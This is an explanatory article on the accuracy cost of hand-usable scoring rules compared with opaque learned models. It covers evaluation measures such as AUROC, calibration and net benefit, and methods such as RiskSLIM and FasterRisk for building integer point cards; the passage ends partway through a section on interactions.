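# The accuracy cost of simple scoring rules compared with opaque learned models

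## Scoring rules, learned models and the measures used to compare them

A scoring rule, or risk score, is a predictive model that a person can work by hand. The user assigns a few whole-number points for observed facts about a case, adds them up, and converts the total into a risk or a decision. Doctors use such rules to estimate the chance of death in intensive care, courts use them for bail and parole, and lenders use them to judge the risk of default. In one of the earliest, from 1928, Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners from 0 to 21 to estimate each man's chance of succeeding on parole. The Apgar score for newborns followed in 1952.

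Learned models, whose parameters are fitted to past cases, now do much of the same work as scoring rules, often with far more inputs and with arithmetic too complex for anyone to follow on paper. How much accuracy a user loses by keeping to a scoring rule depends partly on how accuracy is measured, because the usual measures can rank the same two models differently.

### What the models look like

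CHADS₂ is a scoring rule for the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. A panel of experts chose the facts the rule uses and the points for each. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces the rule in full.

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
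| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

A woman of 78 with hypertension and diabetes has 3 points and a risk of 5.9%. An earlier stroke would raise her score to 5 points and her risk to 12.5%. Each further point raises the risk by a little under half.

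The patient, a second doctor or a lawyer can redo this sum, check whether the diabetes entry is right, and ask why turning 75 adds a point when turning 74 does not. A model is auditable when an outsider can use the rule and its inputs to recompute, test and dispute each decision. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, add that it is often trivial to work out what would have to change for a risk score to give a different result.

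Many scoring rules are based on logistic regression, a statistical model that multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the products and a constant to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of −2 gives about 12%, and each one-unit increase in s multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Ustun and Rudin treat a scoring rule as a logistic regression restricted to a few inputs with small whole-number coefficients.

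A gradient-boosted tree model combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into groups by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 62 or has a blood pressure above 140, and assigns a number to each group. The algorithm builds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The sum of the numbers a case receives from all the trees gives its risk. A person can read any one tree, but the same input may appear in hundreds of them, with different cut-offs and in combination with different inputs.

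A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. Training adjusts all the weights together in small steps to reduce the prediction error. When the outcome is yes or no, the last layer is usually a logistic regression on unnamed intermediate quantities computed by the earlier layers.

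### Why a model may be opaque

A model is opaque if a person cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions that are too complicated for anyone to understand from functions that an owner keeps secret. An outsider can see which variables go into a huge but published model and can probe its parts, but may be unable even to run a secret one. Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and she cites evidence that its formula is not complicated. A vendor that wants secrecy also has a reason to keep its model complicated, because competitors could easily reverse-engineer a very short formula.

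A model can also be opaque because its inputs are unreadable. A photograph reaches a model as the brightness of perhaps a million pixels. Publishing every coefficient of a plain logistic regression on those pixels would tell readers very little, because no single pixel means anything. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) adds another cause of opacity, the reader's lack of technical training. A scoring rule does much to remove that cause, since using it takes only addition and a table lookup.

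A simple form therefore does not guarantee a readable model. A rule with five inputs and whole-number points is unreadable if one of the inputs is a vendor's undisclosed "frailty index". A long model's decisions, however, can still have short, exact explanations. Rudin describes a loan model that might contain hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. A rejected applicant needs to see only the condition that applied to her, such as a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts.

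### Ranking

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examine 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They recommend that every study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for people with and without the outcome. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same list.

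The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. Calculating the share of such pairs that the model ranks correctly gives the same number as measuring the area. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

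| Patient | Outcome | Risk, model A | Risk, model B | Patients without the outcome who rank lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 18% | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | yes | 80% | 16% | 6 of 6 |
| 3 | no | 60% | 12% | |
| 4 | yes | 50% | 10% | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | no | 40% | 8% | |
| 6 | yes | 30% | 6% | 4 of 6 |
| 7 | no | 20% | 4% | |
| 8 | no | 15% | 3% | |
| 9 | no | 10% | 2% | |
| 10 | no | 5% | 1% | |

Four patients had the outcome and six did not, which makes 24 pairs. Patients 1 and 2 rank above all six patients without the outcome. Patient 4 ranks below one of those six, patient 3, and patient 6 ranks below two of them, patients 3 and 5. That leaves 6 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 21 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

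A scoring rule has only a handful of possible totals, so it produces many ties. Suppose a rule gave patients 4 and 5 the same total. The usual convention counts a tie as half a pair, which would lower the AUROC to 0.854. Ustun and Rudin give a formula that counts only pairs in strictly the right order, which would lower it to 0.833.

### Calibration

Model B is model A with every risk divided by five. The order of the patients is the same, so the AUROC is again 0.875. But B's risk estimates are far too low. They add up to 0.8 expected events, while A's add up to exactly 4, the number that occurred.

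Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the outcome. The crudest check divides the number of observed events by the number expected, which gives 1 for model A and 5 for model B. A calibration plot is a stricter check. It compares predicted and observed risk across the whole range, which reveals errors that cancel out in the total, such as predicted risks that are too high at the top of the range and too low at the bottom. With a scoring rule, each total score already defines a group for the plot. In practice, ten patients are far too few to assess calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without for a precise curve.

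Good calibration is not enough either. A model that gave all ten patients a risk of 40% would match the total exactly but would not distinguish between patients, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.14 and model B 0.31. Predicting a 40% risk for everyone, which takes no model, scores 0.24 and so does better than B. Brier scores from different populations are hard to compare because they depend on how common the outcome is. Predicting the outcome's overall rate for everyone scores 0.25 when half the people have it, but about 0.01 when one in a hundred does.

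### Decisions at a threshold

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Most decisions based on such estimates need a cut-off. ADNEX's developers used data on 5,909 patients who entered the study between 1999 and 2012. A later team tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. This was an external validation, which tests an unchanged model on people or places not used to build it.

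At a cut-off of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 414/434 or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 296/460 or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 414/578 or 72%.

The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If the same sensitivity and specificity held in a population where one woman in a hundred had a malignant tumour, it would fall below 3%. Some researchers therefore call the AUROC misleading when outcomes are rare, because a model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They argue that the AUROC is a valid measure of ranking at any prevalence, and that deciding how many false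 alarms are tolerable requires a measure that accounts for the harm they cause.

Net benefit is such a measure. For n people and a risk threshold t,

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The threshold sets the price. A surgeon who would choose the more extensive operation at a 10% risk of cancer, but not below it, accepts up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. One false positive therefore costs a ninth of what a true positive gains. For ADNEX the sum is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443. The unit, as Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain, is true positives: the result is worth as much as finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no false alarms.

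That number means little without a comparison to the alternatives. Operating extensively on nobody has a net benefit of 0, and operating extensively on everyone has a net benefit of 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9 = 0.428. The model's advantage over operating extensively on everyone is 0.0144 before rounding. Multiplied by nine, this is equivalent to sparing about 13 women in every 100 an unnecessary extensive operation without missing any additional cancer.

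Net benefit also differs between the two invented models. At a 10% threshold, model A flags nine patients, four of them correctly, for a net benefit of 0.34. Model B flags four, three of them correctly, for 0.29. Treating all ten patients would give 0.33, so model B is worse than treating everyone at this threshold, even though it has the same AUROC as model A.

### Which accuracy?

Real models can also have similar AUROCs but different calibration. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a test of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data on two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and NICE Framingham would select 206, so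 choosing the model with the higher AUROC would nearly double the number of men treated.

Calibration often worsens when a model is used in a new place, because disease rates, referral habits and measuring equipment differ, and because a flexible model may have fitted noise in its original data. The same paper reports that a model of coronary artery disease built at 18 European and American centres predicted risks that were too high and too extreme in Innsbruck. Yet published evaluations often omit calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, notes that appraisals across medicine have repeatedly found it to be the most commonly omitted measure. Comparative studies mostly report differences in AUROC.

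The share of correct classifications, which is what "accuracy" means in ordinary speech, can be worse than incomplete. In the external validation ADNEX underestimated risk: 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it, keeping the model's scores and refitting only their conversion into risks. The Brier score improved from 0.133 to 0.118 and net benefit stayed level, at 0.443 before and 0.444 after. But the share of correct classifications at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%, because the higher risks carried more benign tumours over the line. Counting correct classifications treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equal errors, which nobody who picks a 10% threshold believes. (The gain in calibration is partly automatic, since the correction came from the same 894 women.)

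Replacing an opaque model with a scoring rule can thus worsen ranking, calibration or net benefit, and some of these losses are easier to repair than others. The AUROC stayed at 0.911 throughout the ADNEX exercise because this kind of recalibration never changes the order of the patients. If a scoring rule gives the same total to two people who had different risks under the opaque model, changing the risk assigned to each total cannot separate them. A rule that ranks well but overstates risk needs only a new risk percentage for each total, provided that someone has recorded enough recent outcomes to estimate them.

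## How a learned model becomes a few integer points

Most scoring rules start from a logistic regression, whose coefficients are decimals and whose inputs are often continuous. An analyst turns the regression into points in six steps: choose a few inputs, cut the continuous ones into bands, refit the regression on the banded inputs, divide the coefficients by a common constant, round to whole numbers, and work out a risk for each possible total. Newer programs merge several of these steps or search for the whole numbers directly, but they still produce a card of points that a person can add up.

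### The steps by hand

Suppose an analyst wants to predict heart attacks and has kept three inputs: age, an earlier heart attack and smoking. Banding replaces age in years with a yes-or-no input, "60 or over". The original coefficient for age gave the effect of one extra year, so it no longer applies and the analyst has to refit the model. Say the new coefficients are 0.62 for age 60 or over, 1.30 for an earlier attack and 0.35 for smoking, with a constant of −3.0. These numbers are in log-odds, the score that logistic regression turns into a probability.

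The analyst next picks a constant B, the amount of log-odds that one point will stand for. Each coefficient β becomes

points = β/B, rounded to the nearest whole number.

With B = 0.35 the three inputs get 2, 4 and 1 points (from 1.77, 3.71 and 1). For a person whose points add up to T, the risk is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(β₀ + B × T))),

where β₀ is the regression's constant, here −3.0. A smoker of 65 has 3 points and a risk of 12.5%, compared with 11.6% from the unrounded coefficients. If she has also had a heart attack she has 7 points and a risk of 36.6%, compared with 32.5%. Both risks come out too high because two of the three coefficients went up in the rounding. The analyst can correct much of this by fitting β₀ and B again, with the total as the only input.

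A smaller B makes the points more exact but harder to remember and add in one's head. With B = 0.05, the points would be 12, 26 and 7, which reproduce the regression almost perfectly.

### A card for breast lesions

Liu and colleagues print a card that their program, FasterRisk, built from a public dataset of 961 breast lesions, 46% of them malignant. All the patients had a biopsy, so the card's risk estimates do not apply to women in general screening.

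| Fact about the lesion or patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |

| Total | −7 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of malignancy | 6.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 17.9% | 22.8% | 28.6% | 35.2% | 42.4% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

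A woman of 64 whose lesion is oval with a circumscribed margin has a total of −2 − 5 + 3 = −4 and a risk of 13.8%. At 59, her total would have been −7 and her risk 6.0%. If a second radiologist judged the margin to be neither circumscribed nor spiculated, her total would rise to 1 and her risk to 42.4%. The reading of the margin therefore affects her risk more than anything else on her card.

The second patient is 71, with an irregular lesion and a spiculated margin. Her total is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which falls in the last column, at 71.4%.

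The formula behind the table has a constant of −2 points and a multiplier of about 3.28:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(T − 2)/3.28)).

These two numbers reproduce every risk on the card. The multiplier is 1/B, so each point adds about 0.30 to the log-odds and raises the odds of malignancy by 36%. For the first patient, the exponent is 1.83 and the risk is 13.8%, as printed. For the second patient, the formula gives 89%, but the card shows 71.4% because its last column covers all totals from 5 upwards and gives the risk for a total of exactly 5. The difference doesn't matter to a doctor who would do a biopsy at either risk, but a patient who asks about her chances gets an answer that is too low.

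The card's AUROC was 0.854 on the lesions used to build it and 0.853 on the fifth of the data held back for testing. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) reports results for other models on different splits of the same dataset. Logistic regression with 11 inputs and unrounded coefficients reached 0.851, and XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, reached 0.845. Those models' results varied by 0.03 or more between test groups of about a hundred lesions, so these differences are noise. On this dataset, using five lines of whole numbers did not visibly lower the AUROC.

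FasterRisk produced a second card from the same data. It drops the oval shape, adds 1 point for age 45 or over, and has a slightly higher test AUROC of 0.859. The woman of 64 now has −5 + 1 + 3 = −1 points, and this card's table puts her risk at 21.9%. A doctor who does a biopsy at a risk of 20% or more would do one under the second card but not under the first, and the AUROCs give no good reason to prefer either card. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. When it contains many cards, the analyst can choose one that fits medical knowledge, but the choice changes the estimated risks of individual patients.

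### Why rounding a penalised regression does worse

Analysts often choose the inputs with an L1 penalty, also known as the lasso. The fitting program minimizes the model's error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, which removes their inputs from the model, but it also shrinks every coefficient that remains. Cutting 50 inputs to five takes such a heavy penalty that the five remaining coefficients come out much too small.

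Rounding then adds a second error. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the largest coefficients of a penalised model are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, and three common ways of rounding them give very different scorecards.

| Method | Points for the six inputs |
|---|---|
| Nearest whole number | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rescale so that the largest is 5, then round | 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| Unit weights | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

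Plain rounding drops half the inputs, because their coefficients round to zero, and it turns coefficients of 1.45 and 0.83 into the same single point. Rescaling the coefficients first keeps their proportions, but the penalty used to fit the model has already distorted those. Unit weighting, which Burgess used for his parole score, keeps only the direction of each effect.

Ustun and Rudin compared the three methods with their own program, RiskSLIM, which chooses whole-number points directly. They used six public datasets and allowed at most five inputs, with points from −5 to 5. Each cell below gives the test AUROC, followed by the calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted risk for a point total and the share of people with that total who had the outcome.

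| Outcome to predict | Plain rounding | Rescaled rounding | Unit weights | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.787, 10.5% | 0.813, 19.5% | 0.814, 25.4% | 0.854, 2.6% |
| Breast cancer | 0.832, 10.5% | 0.846, 16.2% | 0.842, 8.5% | 0.843, 5.0% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.890, 22.1% | 0.951, 8.0% | 0.969, 19.9% | 0.989, 1.8% |
| Rearrest after prison | 0.555, 7.3% | 0.692, 24.2% | 0.698, 21.8% | 0.699, 2.4% |
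| Spam e-mail | 0.620, 15.0% | 0.875, 29.5% | 0.861, 33.4% | 0.928, 11.7% |
| Response to a marketing call | 0.574, 2.6% | 0.700, 11.2% | 0.715, 6.2% | 0.760, 1.3% |

Plain rounding has the lowest AUROC on every dataset, mostly because it removes inputs. On the marketing data, the final version had no inputs left, so it predicted the same 11.9% risk for everyone, close to the 11.3% of people who responded.

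Unit weights and rescaling harm the ranking much less. For rearrest, a card that gives every input one point ranks people as well as the optimised card, to within 0.001, but the risks it assigns are off by 22 percentage points on average.

That second figure makes the older methods look worse than necessary. The benchmark put each total straight into the logistic formula, treating one point as one unit of log-odds even when rescaling had multiplied the coefficients several-fold. Dividing the total by the multiplier first would remove much of the error. Ustun and Rudin tried a similar repair, fitting a new logistic curve from totals to risks, which improved calibration. The repair could not restore deleted inputs, or help where people with a higher total had the outcome less often than people with a lower one.

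### Searching the whole numbers with a proof: RiskSLIM

RiskSLIM takes a table of past cases, a list of candidate inputs and the user's limits on the card. It returns the points and a measure of how far the card could be from the best one possible. It looks for the whole-number points that minimise

(1/n) × Σ ln(1 + e^(−y × s)) + C₀ × (number of inputs used).

The sum runs over all n cases; y is 1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not, and s is the case's total, including the constant. The first term is the logistic loss, which is larger when the model assigned a lower probability to what actually happened. For a case where the outcome happened, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave it a 90% risk and 2.30 if the model gave it 10%. The second term adds a fixed penalty, C₀, for each input on the card. Unlike the L1 penalty, it does not depend on the size of an input's points, so it does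 not shrink the points of the inputs that stay.

The spam data has 57 candidate inputs. There are about 4.2 million ways to choose five of them and ten possible non-zero points for each, which makes some 419 billion possible cards before counting the choices for the constant. RiskSLIM can avoid checking them one by one because the loss is shaped like a bowl. A flat plane that touches a bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else, so several such planes together give a lower bound on the loss that is quick to compute. The solver splits the possible cards into regions and uses this bound to find a loss that no card in a region can beat. If that loss is worse than that of the best card found so far, the solver discards the whole region. Once no remaining region can hold a better card, the best one found is provably optimal.

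If a card performs badly despite this proof of optimality, the cause must be the limits placed on the card, such as allowing only five inputs. After ordinary rounding, an analyst cannot tell whether the cause is those limits or a poor rounding method. The user can also add requirements to the search, for instance that the card use at most three age cut-offs, or that it include hypertension if it includes sex.

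RiskSLIM often stops before it has proved that its scorecard is optimal. Within 20 minutes it finished the proof on only two of the six datasets, breast cancer and mushrooms. On the spam data it stopped with an optimality gap of 27.8%. Its scorecard had a loss of 0.349, and the solver could not rule out another with a loss as low as 0.252. Even a complete proof shows only that the scorecard is optimal for the training data and the bands that the analyst supplied.

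RiskSLIM has another weakness that more computing time would not fix. One point always equals one unit of log-odds, so an input with a true effect of 0.4 must get either zero points or one point, which is 2.5 times its true effect.

### A faster search with a multiplier: FasterRisk

FasterRisk takes similar data and returns a collection of cards within minutes. It first uses a beam search to look for a good model with few inputs and decimal coefficients. Starting from no inputs, it tries adding each candidate, keeps the ten best one-input models, tries adding a second input to each of those, and again keeps the ten best. It continues until the models have as many inputs as the user asked for. It keeps the coefficients between −5 and 5 but uses no L1 penalty, which would shrink them.

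The program then builds a pool of alternatives by swapping one input in the best model for another. It keeps a substitute if the loss rises by no more than a set margin, usually 30%, and refits the coefficients. This margin is wide enough that the pool can contain models noticeably worse than the best one.

The last stage turns each model in the pool into points. FasterRisk tries 20 multipliers, from 1 up to the value that brings the largest coefficient to 5. For each multiplier, it rounds the coefficients one at a time, choosing at every step the change that adds least to the estimated error from rounding so far. Rounding one coefficient up can therefore make it better to round a related one down later. The program keeps the multiplier whose scorecard has the lowest loss. The user never sees the multiplier, because it affects only the table of risks.

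Liu and colleagues prove a limit on what this rounding can cost. For coefficients with fractional parts u (the part after the decimal point, for positive numbers), the total loss over n cases rises by at most

√(n × Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢ × xᵢⱼ)² × uⱼ × (1 − uⱼ)),

where xᵢⱼ is the value of input j for case i and lᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 for that case. The limit is zero if the coefficients are already whole numbers, and an input contributes most when its coefficient lies halfway between two of them.

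In tests on six datasets, FasterRisk had a higher AUROC than RiskSLIM and the rounding methods. RiskSLIM reached the 15-minute time limit on models with more than four inputs for the income data, and on models with more than one input for a set of credit records from the scoring company FICO. FasterRisk still had a higher AUROC when RiskSLIM was given an hour. Part of FasterRisk's advantage comes from the multiplier rather than from speed, since the multiplier lets it choose from cards that RiskSLIM cannot represent.

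In return, the analyst gives up the certificate of optimality. Beam search assumes that one of the best five-input models contains one of the best four-input models, which can fail when two inputs are informative only together. If a FasterRisk card performs badly, the analyst again has to guess whether a better one exists.

### Optimising the decision

The logistic loss measures how good the probabilities are at every level of risk, including levels where a better probability wouldn't change anyone's decision. Chi and Birbil choose the points that maximise net benefit, averaged over a set of risk thresholds such as 10%, 20%, and so on to 90%. Their integer program, RSS-DNB, takes the cases, the thresholds and a weight for each threshold, and chooses both the points and a cut-off on the total score for each threshold. It needs no logistic curve because the predicted risk for each range of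 totals between two cut-offs is the share of training cases in that range who had the outcome.

Their example predicts serious late payment from the records of 150,000 borrowers.

| Fact about the borrower | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 52 or over | −2 |
| Each tenth of the credit limit in use, up to 15 tenths | 1 |
| Eight or more open loans and credit lines | 1 |
| At least one real-estate loan | −1 |
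| Any earlier late payment | 9 |

| Total | 9 or less | 10–14 | 15–17 | 18–19 | 20 | 21–24 | 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2.8% | 14.0% | 26.8% | 37.1% | 48.9% | 53.4% | 90.0% |

A 40-year-old borrower who uses 60% of her credit limit and has nine credit lines, no mortgage and one late payment gets 6 + 1 + 9 = 16 points, which corresponds to a risk of 26.8%. A lender with a risk threshold of 10% would flag her and anyone else with 10 points or more.

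Chi and Birbil compared their program with RiskSLIM, logistic regression and XGBoost on eight public datasets. All four methods had test AUROCs of at least 0.99 on two datasets, bankruptcy and mushrooms. Results for the other six follow, with the average number of inputs in brackets for the two point-based methods.

| Outcome to predict | RiskSLIM | RSS-DNB | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
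| Income over $50,000 | 0.881 (23) | 0.880 (22) | 0.891 | 0.894 |
| Malignant breast tumour, from cell samples | 0.990 (4) | 0.985 (7) | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Survival after breast cancer surgery | 0.500 (0) | 0.662 (2) | 0.684 | 0.666 |
| Coronary artery disease | 0.853 (20) | 0.819 (16) | 0.870 | 0.892 |
| Malignant breast lesion, from mammograms | 0.848 (6) | 0.845 (7) | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| Spam e-mail | 0.969 (36) | 0.951 (33) | 0.959 | 0.987 |

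Apart from the surgery data, RiskSLIM's cards score at most 0.04 below XGBoost. But many of them are long, and cards with 23 or 36 lines are too long to memorise. In Ustun and Rudin's tests, RiskSLIM with at most five inputs reached 0.854 on the income data and 0.928 on the spam data. On both datasets, removing the limit on length closes about two thirds of the gap between the five-line card and XGBoost. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different splits and ranges of points.

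On the surgery data, RiskSLIM returned a card with no inputs. A likely cause is that each point is fixed at one unit of log-odds. The three inputs are the patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of affected lymph nodes, and a whole unit of log-odds for each year of age would be far too steep.

XGBoost's advantage might also have been larger with other settings and less processed data. Chi and Birbil ran it with one fixed set of settings, and they converted categories and some continuous measurements into yes-or-no inputs before giving the same data to every method. XGBoost could not use the detail this conversion removed, so the table is of little use for judging how much accuracy banding loses.

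RSS-DNB was well calibrated, and significantly better calibrated than XGBoost across the eight datasets. Although it optimises net benefit, it did not achieve significantly more of it than the other methods. On the coronary artery disease dataset, which has 303 patients, its average net benefit over the thresholds was 0.359 on the training data and 0.206 on new patients, the lowest of the eight methods. Net benefit changes only when a case crosses a threshold, so a few patients in a small dataset can determine where the cut-offs go.

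It did better on the credit data, where a quarter of the borrowers served as the test set. A four-input card had an AUROC of 0.841, equal to logistic regression with eight inputs and slightly above XGBoost at 0.839. RiskSLIM, also with four inputs, reached 0.814. The program is slow at this size because it needs a separate yes-or-no unknown for every person at every threshold, or nearly 300,000 unknowns for the income data. On several of the public datasets, the solver reached its ten-minute limit without proving that its card was the best. Chi and Birbil also offer a faster random search, but it cannot prove that a card is the best.

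### Starting from trees

All of these methods fit a linear model to candidate bands that the analyst has already chosen. Programs that start from decision trees can automate part of that work. AutoScore, which Xie and colleagues published in 2020, ranks the candidate inputs with a random forest, an average of many decision trees. It then cuts the continuous inputs into bands and derives the points from a regression. The forest only helps choose the inputs, so the final card has the same weaknesses as one made by hand.

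Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, build the card out of the trees themselves. They restrict boosting to trees with a single question, such as "is the patient 60 or over?", and a short list of permitted cut-offs. In each round the program picks the question that most reduces the remaining error and adds a small correction to the log-odds of the people on each side of it. For a group of people with current predictions p, the correction is

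Σ(y − p)/Σ p(1 − p),

multiplied by a learning rate such as 0.05, where y is 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for the others. Suppose the model currently gives a 20% risk to each of 100 people over 60, and 30 of them have the outcome. The numerator is 30 − 20 = 10 and the denominator 16, so the full correction is 0.625 and the program adds 0.03. The same question can come up in many rounds. At the end the program adds up all its corrections, which leaves one line on the card, and questions that it never picked do not appear.

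Georgantas and Richiardi tested the method on twelve datasets, with 50 random splits of each. These are the AUROCs for the four with a yes-or-no outcome.

| Dataset | AutoScore | Gradient boosted risk score | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, future disease | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.756 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.820 |
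| Home-equity credit | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.801 |

The boosted scores lose between 0.003 and 0.025 against XGBoost, this time tuned for each dataset. AutoScore loses between 0.017 and 0.037. Georgantas and Richiardi report that the boosted scores' advantage over AutoScore is statistically significant on all four datasets, but the 50 splits reuse the same people, which makes such tests too likely to find a significant difference. Ordinary logistic regression, with no rounding, beats the boosted scores on three of the four datasets.

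The difference in length is clearer. The boosted scores used 17.0 rules on average, counting each cut-off as a rule, about 60% fewer than AutoScore's 41.4. For outcomes that measure the time until an event, the difference was much smaller, with 29.2 rules against 34. The boosted scores lost the most accuracy on continuous outcomes, where their squared error was 20% above XGBoost's on house prices and 31% above on insurance data.

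The points in these scores are decimals. In the card for heart failure, smoking adds 1.1, a body mass index of 30 or more adds 0.9, and a heart that pumps out less than half its blood with each beat adds 1.9. Multiplying the points by ten gives whole numbers, but they go up to 19. Each point total is a logarithm of relative risk, so smoking multiplies the risk by e^1.1, or about three. Age adds 0.9 points from 60 to 69 and 1.6 from 70. Georgantas and Richiardi point out that these age points, taken literally, mean a person's risk of heart failure doubles on their seventieth birthday.

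## Where accuracy is lost, and why the loss is often small

A scoring rule can predict less well than a learned model because it uses fewer inputs, replaces measurements with bands, rounds the weights, and adds up the effects of its inputs as if each effect were independent of the other inputs. Rounding is the most visible of these changes and usually reduces accuracy the least.

### Dropped inputs and bands

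Dropping an input loses only the information that the remaining inputs lack. If two blood tests rise and fall together, a card can omit one of them with almost no loss of accuracy, even when each predicts the outcome well by itself. Omitting a weaker predictor may reduce accuracy more if it is unrelated to everything else on the card.

Categorisation, or banding, discards the differences between people in the same band. A card with the line "60 or over" gives the same points at 61 and 90, but different points at 59 and 60. The loss depends mainly on the number and position of the cut-offs. Suppose that an input is normally distributed and has a linear effect on the log-odds. A single cut-off at the median keeps 64% of the input's variance, which is the share that lies between the bands rather than within them. Two well-placed cut-offs keep 81%, three keep 88% and four keep 92%. A single cut-off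 that separates only the highest 16% of people keeps 44%.

Bands can also improve a model. A logistic regression that takes age in years has to change the log-odds by the same amount for every year. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that she knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare where a straight line suits age. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off. Three or four bands can follow that shape, unlike a single coefficient, so a banded card may be more accurate than a plain regression but less accurate than a model that fits the curve.

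### Rounding

An analyst who divides a coefficient by B and rounds to the nearest whole number changes it by at most B/2 on the log-odds scale. If k of the facts on the card apply to a person, the errors in that person's score add up to at most

k × B/2.

The total gets that large only if every coefficient is off by the maximum and in the same direction. If the errors are instead independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −B/2 and B/2, each has a variance of B²/12. The standard deviation of their sum, which is the typical size of the error, is then

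B × √(k/12).

With B = 0.4 and k = 6, the worst-case error is 1.2 and the typical error is about 0.28. For someone with a true risk of 20%, the typical error would change the estimate to 16% or 25%, and the worst-case error would change it to 7% or 45%.

Rounding usually changes the order of patients less than these figures suggest. When two patients share a fact, its rounding error shifts both scores equally, so only the facts on which they differ can reverse their order. Most patients are also much further apart than 0.28 on the log-odds scale. For example, risks of 5% and 40% differ by 2.5.

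The bound assumes rounding to the nearest whole number, so it does not cover cards whose points experts chose by judgement.

### Interactions

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, a bank might see fraud mainly when a payment card's country differs from the country of the purchase.

| Card issued abroad | Purchase made abroad | Risk of fraud |
|---|---|---|
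| no | no | low |
| yes | no | high |
| no | yes | high |
| yes | yes | low |

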